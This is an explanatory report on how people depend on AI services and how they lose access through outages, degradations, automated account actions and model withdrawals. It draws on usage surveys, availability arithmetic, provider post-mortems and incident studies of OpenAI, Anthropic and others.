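# Service outages and automated account suspensions when people depend on AI systems

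## What it means to depend on an AI service, and how access is lost

AI services are programs that answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The AI model behind such a program usually runs in a data centre, not on the user's phone or laptop. A company that runs a model and offers access to it is an AI provider. Some people use the provider's own app. Others use another company's product, such as a doctor's dictation software, which sends requests to the model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. Neither product works without the provider, so the user loses access, often without warning, if the provider's machines fail or if the provider closes the account or takes the model out of service.

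### How many people use AI services, and for what

CTV News reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. By September the company was reporting 1.2 billion users a week. The number of distinct people is probably lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted logged-in users by their login and other visitors by a browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people use ChatGPT.

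Surveys avoid that problem, though the ones below cover only the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which about a quarter used chatbots daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the share who used them at all at 49%, up from 33% in 2024. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman), which draws on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos, puts the share of adults using AI at least six days a week at 8% in March 2026 and 19% in August. Pew's daily share in February was about three times Epoch's in March, so the level clearly depends on how the pollster asks, and the growth within each series is better evidence than any single percentage.

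Work is one of the two most common uses of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a chart from its February survey, shows that 42% of adults search for information with chatbots and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a higher figure from another survey series, in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May. In the same series, however, generative AI use accounts for only 6.3% of total work hours. If the 45.2% account for all of those hours and work about as long as everyone else, they spend an average of roughly 14% of their working time with AI, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Many use it less regularly. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study in which 28% of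 employees used AI at least weekly.

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on the definition. One adult in ten told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a figure of 27% of adults from a May survey by Elon University, but its category is much wider. It includes people who use AI to amuse themselves or to rehearse situations they might face, as well as those who turn to it when lonely. Pew's 10% is the better starting point for estimating how many people look to a chatbot for comfort.

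Health questions are more common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to try to work out what is causing their symptoms, 20% for help with lab results, and 15% for help deciding whether to go to a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a similar share, 32% over the past year. In Pew's February survey, only 20% reported getting "medical advice", probably because many people who ask about a lab result do not think of the answer as advice.

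### A practical test for dependence

None of these figures measures dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day may lose very little when it stops working, because a search engine would answer most of them. Someone else may use one only twice a year, but for a decision they can't get any other help with.

A practical test of dependence is what the user cannot do, or cannot do safely, when access stops, and how quickly they can find a substitute. Dependence is high when the task is important and the substitute is slow, poor or missing. People can often continue without the service, but not always safely. A nurse can take over by hand a job that software has done for a year, but may be out of practice, and the ward may no longer have the staff for it.

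The average office worker seems to lose only a modest amount of time without AI. The survey series that Nordqvist reports also estimates that generative AI saves time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. Averaged over only the people who use it, that is about two hours in a 40-hour week, so they would lose roughly that much in a week without it. The amount varies widely between people, though, and it would be larger for those who can't go straight back to the old way of working. The longer people have been away from it, the less likely they are to manage that.

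For *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked people in four English-speaking countries whether they would be "significantly impacted" if AI tools were unavailable. Among 170 respondents, 15.3% said yes for work and 34.1% said yes for personal life. The gap is hard to interpret because the question about personal life named navigation apps as an example, and many of those respondents may have been thinking of maps. The answers date from September 2024, before AI agents did much of anyone's work, so the 15.3% is probably lower than the figure would be now.

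Emotional reliance seems to be concentrated in a minority of those who seek support from AI. In September 2025 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 353 adults who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Its report, *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment*, found that 56% felt little or no attachment to the AI they use most and 16% felt very or extremely attached. Applying that 16% to Pew's one in ten gives about 1.6% of US adults, or some four million people. This estimate is crude because the two surveys worded their questions differently and Verasight's sample was small. Attachment is also not quite the same as dependence, since a person may feel nothing for a chatbot and still have nobody else to ask. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 59% of the wider group of social users in the Elon survey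 agreed that AI gives them the support they need.

For health uses, the second half of the test, whether the person has a substitute, matters most. HealthDay (2026) reported a national survey in which, among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to pay for one. If that 14% lose access to the chatbot, a doctor's appointment is not a ready replacement. Another chatbot may be, and opening one takes a minute, but it will lack the earlier conversations and any saved records. That loss matters more to someone who has been tracking a chronic illness for months than to someone asking about a rash.

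### Three users

Three invented but ordinary cases show how differently the test can come out.

A freelance developer, for example, gives several AI agents a list of programming jobs each evening and reviews the results in the morning. Agents are programs that let a model work through many steps without supervision, such as writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again. Nobody monitors the agents overnight, so a failure can waste the whole night. The developer can switch to a substitute within hours if they keep their code and instructions outside the provider's systems and already have an account elsewhere. Otherwise, switching could take days.

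A second user talks to a chatbot every night before bed, mostly about loneliness and sometimes about worse things. If the service becomes unavailable, any rival chatbot will answer, but it won't have the past year of conversations, and its manner will be different. The user's friends are asleep, and although a crisis line is open, the user may not think an ordinary bad night is reason enough to call.

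The third is a clinic with six doctors. Software records each consultation, an AI model drafts the note, and the doctor corrects and signs it. If the model becomes unavailable, the doctors can all type notes themselves, more slowly, so care continues at first. Over the day, though, appointments run late, or doctors put off their notes until evening and write them from memory. The clinic bought the software from a vendor, has no contract with the AI provider whose model drafts the notes, and may not know which provider that is.

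### How access ends

An outage is a period in which some or all users cannot use a service. In a degradation, the service still responds, but slowly, with errors, with missing features or with worse output. Both usually affect many people at once and last for hours. Providers write their own status pages, which publicly list current and past incidents. Degradation can be harder for the clinic to deal with than an outage, because doctors know to type when the software is down but may not notice when its drafts become slightly less accurate.

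An account action is a warning, restriction, suspension or ban that a provider applies to a particular user or organisation. A suspension blocks the account for a time or pending review, while a ban ends access unless an appeal succeeds. Many of these are automated account actions, which software triggers before any person has looked at the case. A suspended developer will see no problem on the provider's status page, because the service is still working for everyone else. The developer may also lose access to stored conversations, files and settings, and would then have to start again with another provider from whatever copies they kept.

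Withdrawal is the deliberate removal of a model or product, by company decision or government order. The best-known example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a model to which some users had grown attached. A company can announce a retirement months ahead and offer a newer model as a replacement, but a government order may leave no time for such preparation, and its duration may be unknown.

| | Outage or degradation | Account action | Withdrawal |
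|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Many users at once | One user or organisation | Everyone using that model or product, or everyone an order covers |
| Usual length | Minutes to hours | Days to permanent | Permanent, or unknown |
| Warning | Rarely any | Often none | Often weeks or months; little or none under an order |
| Stored data | Normally intact, but out of reach for a while | May be lost with the account | Usually stays, though the new model may handle it differently |
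| Sensible first response | Wait, or switch for the day | Appeal, and switch | Move to a replacement and test it |

The right response to losing access depends on the cause. Waiting is reasonable during an outage, but it won't restore a banned account. A second account with the same provider doesn't help during an outage, and the provider may suspend it along with the first.

### What an availability figure allows

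Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works as promised. Providers and their customers express it as a percentage, and the percentages look closer together than they are. A year has 8,760 hours, so the downtime a figure allows is

downtime = (1 − availability) × 8,760 hours.

| Availability | Downtime in a year | Downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
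| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |

A service's availability figure depends a good deal on the period measured. A single ten-hour outage leaves availability at a respectable-sounding 99.89% for the year, but at 98.6% for the month in which it happened.

The percentage also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. Ten hours of downtime could be a single failure or 120 failures of five minutes each, about one every three days. If the short failures come at random times of day and the developer's agents run for ten hours a night, about 50 of the 120 will happen during a run. Agents that save their progress and try again will lose a few minutes each time. If a dropped connection ends the job, the developer will lose part of the work from up to 50 nights in the year, compared with one night for a single long failure.

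By contrast, the person who talks to a chatbot at night would be affected more by the one long failure. Only about three of the 120 short failures would affect a half-hour conversation, each causing a wait of five minutes or less. A ten-hour failure that begins in the evening would make the chatbot unavailable all night, possibly when the person badly needed to talk. The clinic would meet roughly 29 short failures during its opening hours (eight hours a day, five days a week), and most would only delay a draft. One long failure would mean a full day of typing for six doctors if it began on a Monday morning, but it would not affect the clinic if it happened on a Sunday.

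Averages hide partial failures too. When a provider measures availability by requests, a fault that shuts out one user in twenty for a full day lowers the figure about as much as 72 minutes of downtime for everybody. The provider may also count degraded answers as successful. Availability figures normally exclude account actions such as bans, so a banned user can go without service for a month while the provider truthfully reports 100% availability.

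Failures also add up along a chain of suppliers. Suppose the clinic's vendor keeps its own software running 99.9% of the time, the model it calls is available 99.5% of the time, and the two fail independently. Both must work for a note to appear, so the clinic can get drafts about 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995). It would be without drafts for about 52 hours a year, compared with the 8.8 hours it would expect from the vendor's figure alone.

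## How AI services go down

A chatbot's answer depends on many systems, most of which have little to do with AI, and a fault in almost any of them can stop the answer. In most of the outages below, nothing was wrong with the model itself. The best evidence about these faults comes from post-mortems, in which a company explains after an outage what went wrong and what it will change. OpenAI has published many, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published some.

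### The path of a request

Access to an AI service can fail in the app on the user's own device. In November 2026 the Claude add-in disappeared from Excel, Word and PowerPoint on Macs for people who had signed in to Office with a personal Microsoft account. Claude itself still worked, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status updates. Anthropic advised people to use the web versions of the Office programs in the meantime.

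Next, the service checks who the user is, using a database of accounts and often another company's sign-in system. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic on a fault with Sign in with Apple that mainly stopped new users from registering in the iPhone app, though they could still register with Google or an email address. People who have already logged in can often keep working through a login failure, because their device holds a temporary pass. Software that uses the API normally sends a secret key with each request instead of logging in, so a provider's API can keep working when people can't log in to its chatbot.

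The request then crosses the internet. Some providers use a company such as Cloudflare to filter out attacks, and every request has to pass through that company's machines before reaching the provider.

In the data centre, a gateway receives the request, and a load balancer sends it to a group of servers that has room for it. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe such a system at Microsoft in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. The load balancer relies on regular health checks of the servers. If the checks miss a fault, it keeps sending requests to servers that can't answer them. About 74% of the serious incidents in their study produced HTTP 500, a general server error, which they took as a sign of this problem.

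Many services also screen prompts for harmful content before they reach the model, and answers before they reach the user. If the screening software fails, the service has to hold the request, refuse it or let it through unchecked. OpenAI offers its screening service, the Moderation API, to other companies. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a fault in the API that lasted more than 36 hours. OpenAI also reported an incident in which slow moderation delayed its image generator, DALL·E.

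Finally, the request reaches the model, which runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. A program called an inference engine loads the model and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, storing intermediate results for the conversation in the GPU's memory. The engine can crash, run out of memory or take too long. Even a finished answer may not arrive, because a machine between the model and the user may close a connection that has carried no data for too long. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests for which the front end reported a timeout although the model went on to complete the answer, so the user got an error and the GPU time was wasted.

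### Why AI services are harder to keep running than websites

An ordinary website can serve many visitors stored copies of its pages, and if a server fails, another cheap one can take over. An AI model has to compute nearly every answer afresh, on GPUs that are expensive and scarce, so a provider can't afford to keep many idle. In the Microsoft system, Ranganathan and colleagues found that the number of spare GPUs limited how much work engineers could move off failing machines.

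If a service that normally uses 80% of its capacity loses 30% of its servers, the remaining 70% can handle only seven-eighths of the requests (70 ÷ 80), so one in eight must wait or fail. If people and programs resend those requests, the load rises while the capacity stays the same.

Long requests cause a disproportionate share of problems. In June 2025 the same Microsoft system finished half of its requests within 0.28 seconds and three quarters within 0.91 seconds, yet timeouts were the most common fault in its inference engines. The engineers' main remedy was streaming, which sends each part of the answer as soon as it is ready, so the connection never looks idle. They also limited how many tokens could be waiting for processing. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. This is only a before-and-after comparison, though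 Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers. The problem has probably grown since, because agents that work for hours have made far longer requests common.

Demand can also rise faster than a provider can add GPUs. On 2 March 2026 thousands of people could not use Claude, and most of those who reported problems got errors when logging in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC and announced at 16:37 that its apps were back. The AI Track's *Claude AI Down Twice in 24 Hours as Demand Surge Strains Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cited unprecedented demand. It also reports that the API for businesses stayed up during the main outage, although a status update had mentioned some failing API methods. Heavy demand only partly explains the outage, since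 it does not account for why the login system failed first.

Restarting a model is slow as well. A server has to load the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before it can answer anything. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and a server can read 2 gigabytes a second, loading takes a little over eight minutes. If 50 servers restart together and share storage that delivers 20 gigabytes a second in total, loading takes about 42 minutes.

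Moving too many GPUs from one model to another at once is risky. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI's API had errors and delays for about 30 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explained that a circuit breaker, a safety switch that stops automatic changes when something looks wrong, had earlier paused part of the system that assigns GPUs to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at the same time and took many inference engines out of service. Engineers had to reassign the machines by hand.

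### Three OpenAI outages

The first of these outages began in Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing large numbers of servers. It decides which server runs which program and starts a replacement when one crashes. Kubernetes manages servers in groups called clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, which assigns the work and keeps the records, and a data plane, the servers that do the work, such as running a model. If the control plane fails, the data plane should be able to keep working for a while without it.

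*API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (OpenAI, 2024) traces the company's outage of 11 December 2024 to a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements, which it was installing to improve reliability. The service's settings made every server send demanding queries to the control plane, the system that manages a cluster of servers, and each query took more work in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to cluster size, a cluster ten times as large put about a hundred times the load on its control plane, because ten times as many servers sent queries that each took ten times as much work. OpenAI had tested the service in a trial cluster and seen no problem, because the fault appeared only above a certain size.

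The failure spread through DNS, the directory that programs use to find each other's network addresses. DNS inside OpenAI's clusters depended on the control plane. Each server kept a copy of recent entries, which hid the damage for about 20 minutes while the rollout continued to more clusters. As the copies expired, programs could no longer find one another, and their new lookups added to the load.

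Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, the same minute customers first noticed a problem. They needed to remove the telemetry service but could only do so through the control planes, which were too overloaded to accept the command. They made clusters smaller, blocked some of the queries and gave the control planes more machines. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because so many programs tried to download what they needed at the same time.

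OpenAI promised to roll out changes in stages while monitoring both the service and the control plane, to set up emergency access to the control plane, and to make the data plane less dependent on it. It also promised regular exercises in which engineers would quickly replace a whole cluster.

A missing emergency tool also prolonged the next outage. Late on 9 June 2025, a daily automatic update to the operating system restarted the network software on many of OpenAI's GPU servers. The restarted program conflicted with another networking program and removed all the servers' routes, the instructions for where to send data, so the GPUs were intact but unreachable. OpenAI reported that errors peaked at about 35% of requests for ChatGPT and 25% for the API.

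Alerts went off immediately, at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time. The error rate was still only about 5% at 1:45 a.m., and the worst period ran from 2:00 to 8:00 a.m. Engineers had no tool for quickly restoring the network connection on a server that had lost it, so they reinstalled the system software on the affected machines. They began using an automated recovery process at 6:49 a.m., more than seven hours after the start, and services recovered fully at 3:00 p.m. OpenAI switched off automatic daily updates on these servers and changed the settings that had caused the conflict. It also began checking its other servers for similar risks and planned regular recovery drills.

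On 2 June 2026, a single fault caused three different problems in OpenAI's products. A configuration change made an internal service keep opening connections to a system that several products shared, until the shared infrastructure ran short of capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Requests to the Responses API waited longer before the model started work. Some ChatGPT users could not log in or continue conversations. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rejected valid requests with HTTP 429, the code for "too many requests", because the system that counts each customer's requests was malfunctioning.

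The 429 code was misleading. Developers who receive it will normally conclude that they have used up their allowance, and may wait or pay for more, when the fault is the provider's. OpenAI's engineers switched off the new configuration and moved traffic away from the damaged infrastructure. They made a separate temporary fix for Codex, which was working again by about 10:35 p.m. Pacific time, 49 minutes after the start. The other two products returned to normal at 12:01 a.m. The post-mortem mentions no lockout like the one in 2024. In it, OpenAI promises stricter checks on configuration changes, trials on a small share of traffic first (canary deployments), and better protection for shared systems.

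OpenAI promised staged rollouts in December 2024, but the same weakness appeared again on 25 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that an incompatible configuration had broken login and other functions in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Engineers removed it after about 51 minutes. A bug in the software that should have blocked the configuration then let an automatic process reinstall it, which disrupted service for another 34 minutes. OpenAI may still have kept its promise for the kind of change that failed in 2024, because a large company has several separate systems for introducing changes.

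### Claude and shared suppliers

In March 2026, Anthropic had two outages whose causes it explained, each affecting a different part of the request path. On 11 March, the main database behind Claude.ai became very slow after routine maintenance. The problem lasted from 14:17 to 17:11 UTC, according to Anthropic's post-mortem, as quoted in zurfer's summary, *Claude.ai Service Outage* (2026). Claude.ai was slow or failed, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could not sign in or renew an expired login. API traffic was unaffected, so a business that had built its own software on Claude would not have noticed.

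Anthropic attributed the outage of 26–27 March to a slow network that disrupted communication between the components that serve Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to its explanation as reproduced by Pingoru (2026), a service that tracks status pages. Engineers fixed the problem by moving the work to healthy infrastructure. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) lists the outage as lasting 9 hours and 46 minutes, but that includes about three hours of monitoring after errors had fallen to their usual level.

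For many other outages the public never learns the cause. On 23 November 2026 errors affected all of Anthropic's main models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic announced it had identified the cause after eight minutes and deployed a fix after 18. It did not name the cause in either update. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the notice for a disruption of about three hours in February, does not give a cause either. When The Next Web (2026) covered an outage on 23 June, it found no published analysis of it. The outages with post-mortems may therefore not be typical, and a count of causes based on them would be unreliable.

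A provider can also become unreachable because another company's systems fail. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare made many websites and services unavailable, including ChatGPT, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. These rows were added to a file that Cloudflare uses to tell human visitors from bots. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes so that it can react quickly to new attacks. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 entries and crashed when the enlarged file exceeded it.

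The outage looked like an attack, which delayed the diagnosis. Only part of the database had received the change, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, even though it ran on separate infrastructure, and some engineers took that as further evidence of an attack. The first errors reached customers at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from customers, and to add switches for turning off a feature across the whole network.

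Cloud companies are another kind of shared supplier. On 23 July 2026, maintenance software at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers worked on more network devices than it should have and removed routes into and out of a region (a group of data centres in one area). OpenAI's engineers moved traffic elsewhere, and the supplier reversed the change. The supplier's automatic defences against attack then activated in other regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors. The whole disruption lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it would run more of its essential services in several regions and work with the supplier on more precise defences.

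### What two studies of incidents found

Two studies used Microsoft's internal records, which include many incidents that never get a public post-mortem. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services. They labelled the causes of a smaller set of serious incidents by hand. Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 high-severity incidents in an inference system over three months, and five engineers sorted them by cause.

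| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Causes | Infrastructure 27.2%; configuration 24.5%; code bugs 21.5%; incorrect use by customers 14.1%; operator error 12.7% | Inference engine 60%; infrastructure 20%; model configuration 16%; operations 4% |
| Incidents that monitors did not detect first | 38.3% | About 26% |
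| How the incidents ended | Improvised fix 22.4%; recovery without intervention 19.7%; rollback 15.2%; configuration fix 13.0%; infrastructure fix 12.1%; fix by a customer or partner 10.0%; code change 7.6% | Monitoring only 48%; urgent code or configuration change 28%; added capacity 10%; restart 9%; rerouting 4%; deleting a deployment 1% |

The cause shares do not show that inference engines became less reliable between the two periods. Ranganathan and colleagues count timeouts, which make up roughly a quarter of all their incidents, as engine failures. But a timeout can be a symptom of another problem, such as a GPU shortage or a sudden rush of requests. Chen and colleagues have no category for engine failures, so similar incidents in their data probably fall under infrastructure, configuration or code. Both studies come from one company, and the shares at OpenAI or Anthropic could be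 quite different.

Chen and colleagues found that incidents in AI services took about 1.7 times as long to fix as those in other cloud services. They don't disclose the actual durations, but the averages on their scale were 1.12 units for AI services and 0.65 for the others. In the other services, people rather than monitors reported only 13.7% of incidents. Part of the gap between AI and other services may exist because the AI services were newer, with nearly half still in development or preview. Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to resolve in April 2025, and longer than about 49 hours in May. These times are much longer than those of the public outages above, but about 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address through which software reaches a particular model, so even long ones may never make the news.

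Engineers often restored service without correcting the original mistake. Bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, but code changes resolved only 7.6%, because returning to an earlier version or changing a setting is faster. In the later study, urgent code and configuration changes took the longest, while rerouting traffic and restarting servers shortened disruptions. Engineers probably restarted servers when the fault was simple and wrote new code when nothing else had worked, so some of the difference in speed comes from the faults themselves. Rerouting also needs healthy GPUs elsewhere, which may be why engineers used it in so few incidents.

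### Failures that look like normal service

Most monitoring software measures whether an answer arrives and how long it takes, but can't easily detect a bad answer. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, the service returned wrong or unusable results without reporting an error. Most of these incidents involved poor output. The rest, 3.8% of all the incidents studied, involved content filters that let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests. The causes included faulty GPUs that produced gibberish.

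The best-documented case is the decline in Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three separate changes to the product. The API and the systems that run the model worked normally throughout.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Long reasoning had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and in the company's tests the model was only slightly less capable at the lower setting. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

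The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning for use in later steps. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once after a break of more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster, but the program deleted it again at every later step. The model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools in odd ways. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

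On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The complaints seemed to contradict each other because the changes affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so someone could have seen the product recover and then get worse again. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It took the company more than a week to find the bug, which had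 passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

Small losses of quality are hard to detect even with a good test. Suppose a model completes 70% of a set of programming tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed to detect such a drop reliably is

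n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the usual success rate and d is the size of the drop. This gives 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.03², or about 3,700 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, but a test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss the drop. By contrast, an outage that makes 35% of requests fail shows up within the first few dozen.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the problem, while users assumed they were at fault. Anthropic had announced the first change in a message inside the product, so the charge of silence is too strong there. It is fairer for the bug, which the company did not know about until users sent specific examples. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to Claude Code's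 standing instructions on each model, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality.

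## How often AI services fail and for how long

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) introduced the AI Incident and Disruption Archive, which lists 5,868 outages and degradations at 30 companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu built the archive to study how AI failures affect people who write automated trading software, but it is also the broadest public record of how often AI services fail.

### Reports and incidents

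Wu collected 8,189 reports from providers' status pages and post-mortems, archived copies of those pages, websites that track them, news stories and developer forums. Where sources disagreed, Wu gave priority to the provider's own page. Wu dated each incident from the earliest reported start, which is often before the provider's first notice.

Many of the reports were repeats. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, opened 35 hourly tickets in a row during a single outage on 10 July 2026. Wu merged reports that were close in time and about the same components, but only if every report in a group matched every other. Without that condition, a chain of small overlaps could join failures that were days apart.

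Nearly half of the 5,868 incidents involved companies that don't train models, so the total is a poor guide to how often AI fails. Cloudflare and three firms that connect software to blockchains account for 2,293 incidents, which Wu included to separate AI failures from other causes of trouble for traders. The 17 companies that train and run their own models had 3,085 incidents. Wu confirmed about 95% of those against a primary source, such as the provider's status page.

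For part of the analysis, Wu kept only disruptions that affected developers (in the API, coding agents or the models themselves) and lasted between one and 24 hours. The means in the last column are the hours divided by the number of disruptions.

| Provider | All incidents | Developer-facing disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Mean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 727 | 303 | 838 | 2.8 |
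| OpenAI | 650 | 175 | 887 | 5.1 |
| xAI | 196 | 61 | 234 | 3.8 |
| Moonshot | 579 | 60 | 180 | 3.0 |
| Google | 97 | 37 | 218 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek | 104 | 20 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Mistral | 201 | 15 | 31 | 2.1 |
| All 17 model companies | 3,085 | 709 | 2,587 | 3.6 |

Anthropic had one of these disruptions every 2.2 days on average, and OpenAI had one every 3.8 days. OpenAI's lasted nearly twice as long, so the two companies' total hours of disruption were almost equal.

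These totals leave out every failure shorter than an hour or longer than a day, and every failure that affected only the chatbot. They also overstate the time without service, because an hour in which one model returned some errors counts the same as an hour in which nothing worked. The period has about 16,000 hours, so OpenAI's 887 hours are 5.5% of it and Anthropic's 838 are 5.2%. If all of those hours had been complete outages, availability would have been below 95% at both companies. Their status pages showed more than 99% for their APIs in 2026, so most of these disruptions must have been partial.

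Adding up the durations of incidents can be misleading. Anthropic's incident log for the first half of November 2026 lists eight closed incidents, which lasted about 98 hours in total (Anthropic, 2026). A fault with Apple sign-in, which mainly affected new accounts, lasted 66 of those hours, and a fault in the tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365 lasted almost 25. The other six incidents, including all those that affected the models directly, lasted less than eight hours combined.

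The counts also depend on how much each company publishes. Over 22 months, the archive has only four incidents for Alibaba's Qwen, four for Tencent's Hunyuan and seven for Baidu. These companies very probably have more failures than they report. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which sell access to models through the cloud, have 41 incidents between them. By contrast, Ranganathan and colleagues counted 156 serious incidents in three months in one of Microsoft's internal systems.

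### Causes that providers name

Wu attributes 27% of the developer-facing disruptions with a stated cause to an upstream cloud supplier, 20% to a deployment or configuration change, 19% to overload, 15% to software bugs and 14% to network routing. However, 95% of the companies' status reports give no root cause. If the same is true of the 709 disruptions, these percentages are based on only about 35 cases, and the 27% for cloud suppliers on nine or ten. Even if the 35 were a random sample, the true share for cloud suppliers could easily be anywhere between 12% and 42%.

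Outages with a disclosed cause are probably not a random sample, since a company may be more willing to name a cause when another company is at fault. During the Microsoft 365 failure in November, Anthropic named Microsoft and linked to its status page. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, Anthropic also blamed an upstream cloud provider for a problem on 28 August 2026. When ChatGPT and Claude both failed on 3 September, neither company gave a reason. A typical report is much shorter than any of these. In *ChatGPT users may encounter issues in conversation* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was investigating a partial outage, and nine minutes later that all services had recovered.

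The shares therefore describe the causes that companies disclose. They are reasonable evidence that suppliers and faulty changes both cause many outages, but not that one causes more than the other.

### The earlier record, and what has changed

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) is the first detailed study of public failure reports. It covers eight services from three providers, up to August 2024. Four are OpenAI's (its API, ChatGPT, DALL·E and Playground, a page for trying out models), three are Anthropic's (its API, Claude and Console, a page similar to Playground), and one is Character.AI, where users talk to invented or historical characters.

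Providers resolved most incidents in half an hour to three hours, and more than 90% within ten hours. Between 6% and 8% lasted longer than a day. These long incidents pull the mean well above the median. ChatGPT's median was 1.3 hours and its mean was 3.6 hours, while Claude's median was 0.9 hours and its mean was 3.2 hours.

Much of that time came after the repair. Chu and colleagues divided each incident into investigating, repairing and checking that the fix had worked. Checking took 60% of the time for OpenAI's API and 48% for Anthropic's. Wu's durations probably include checking too. If they do, and those shares still hold, the average developer-facing disruption took about two hours to find and fix at OpenAI and 1.4 hours at Anthropic. OpenAI's incidents may therefore last longer partly because it waits longer to close them.

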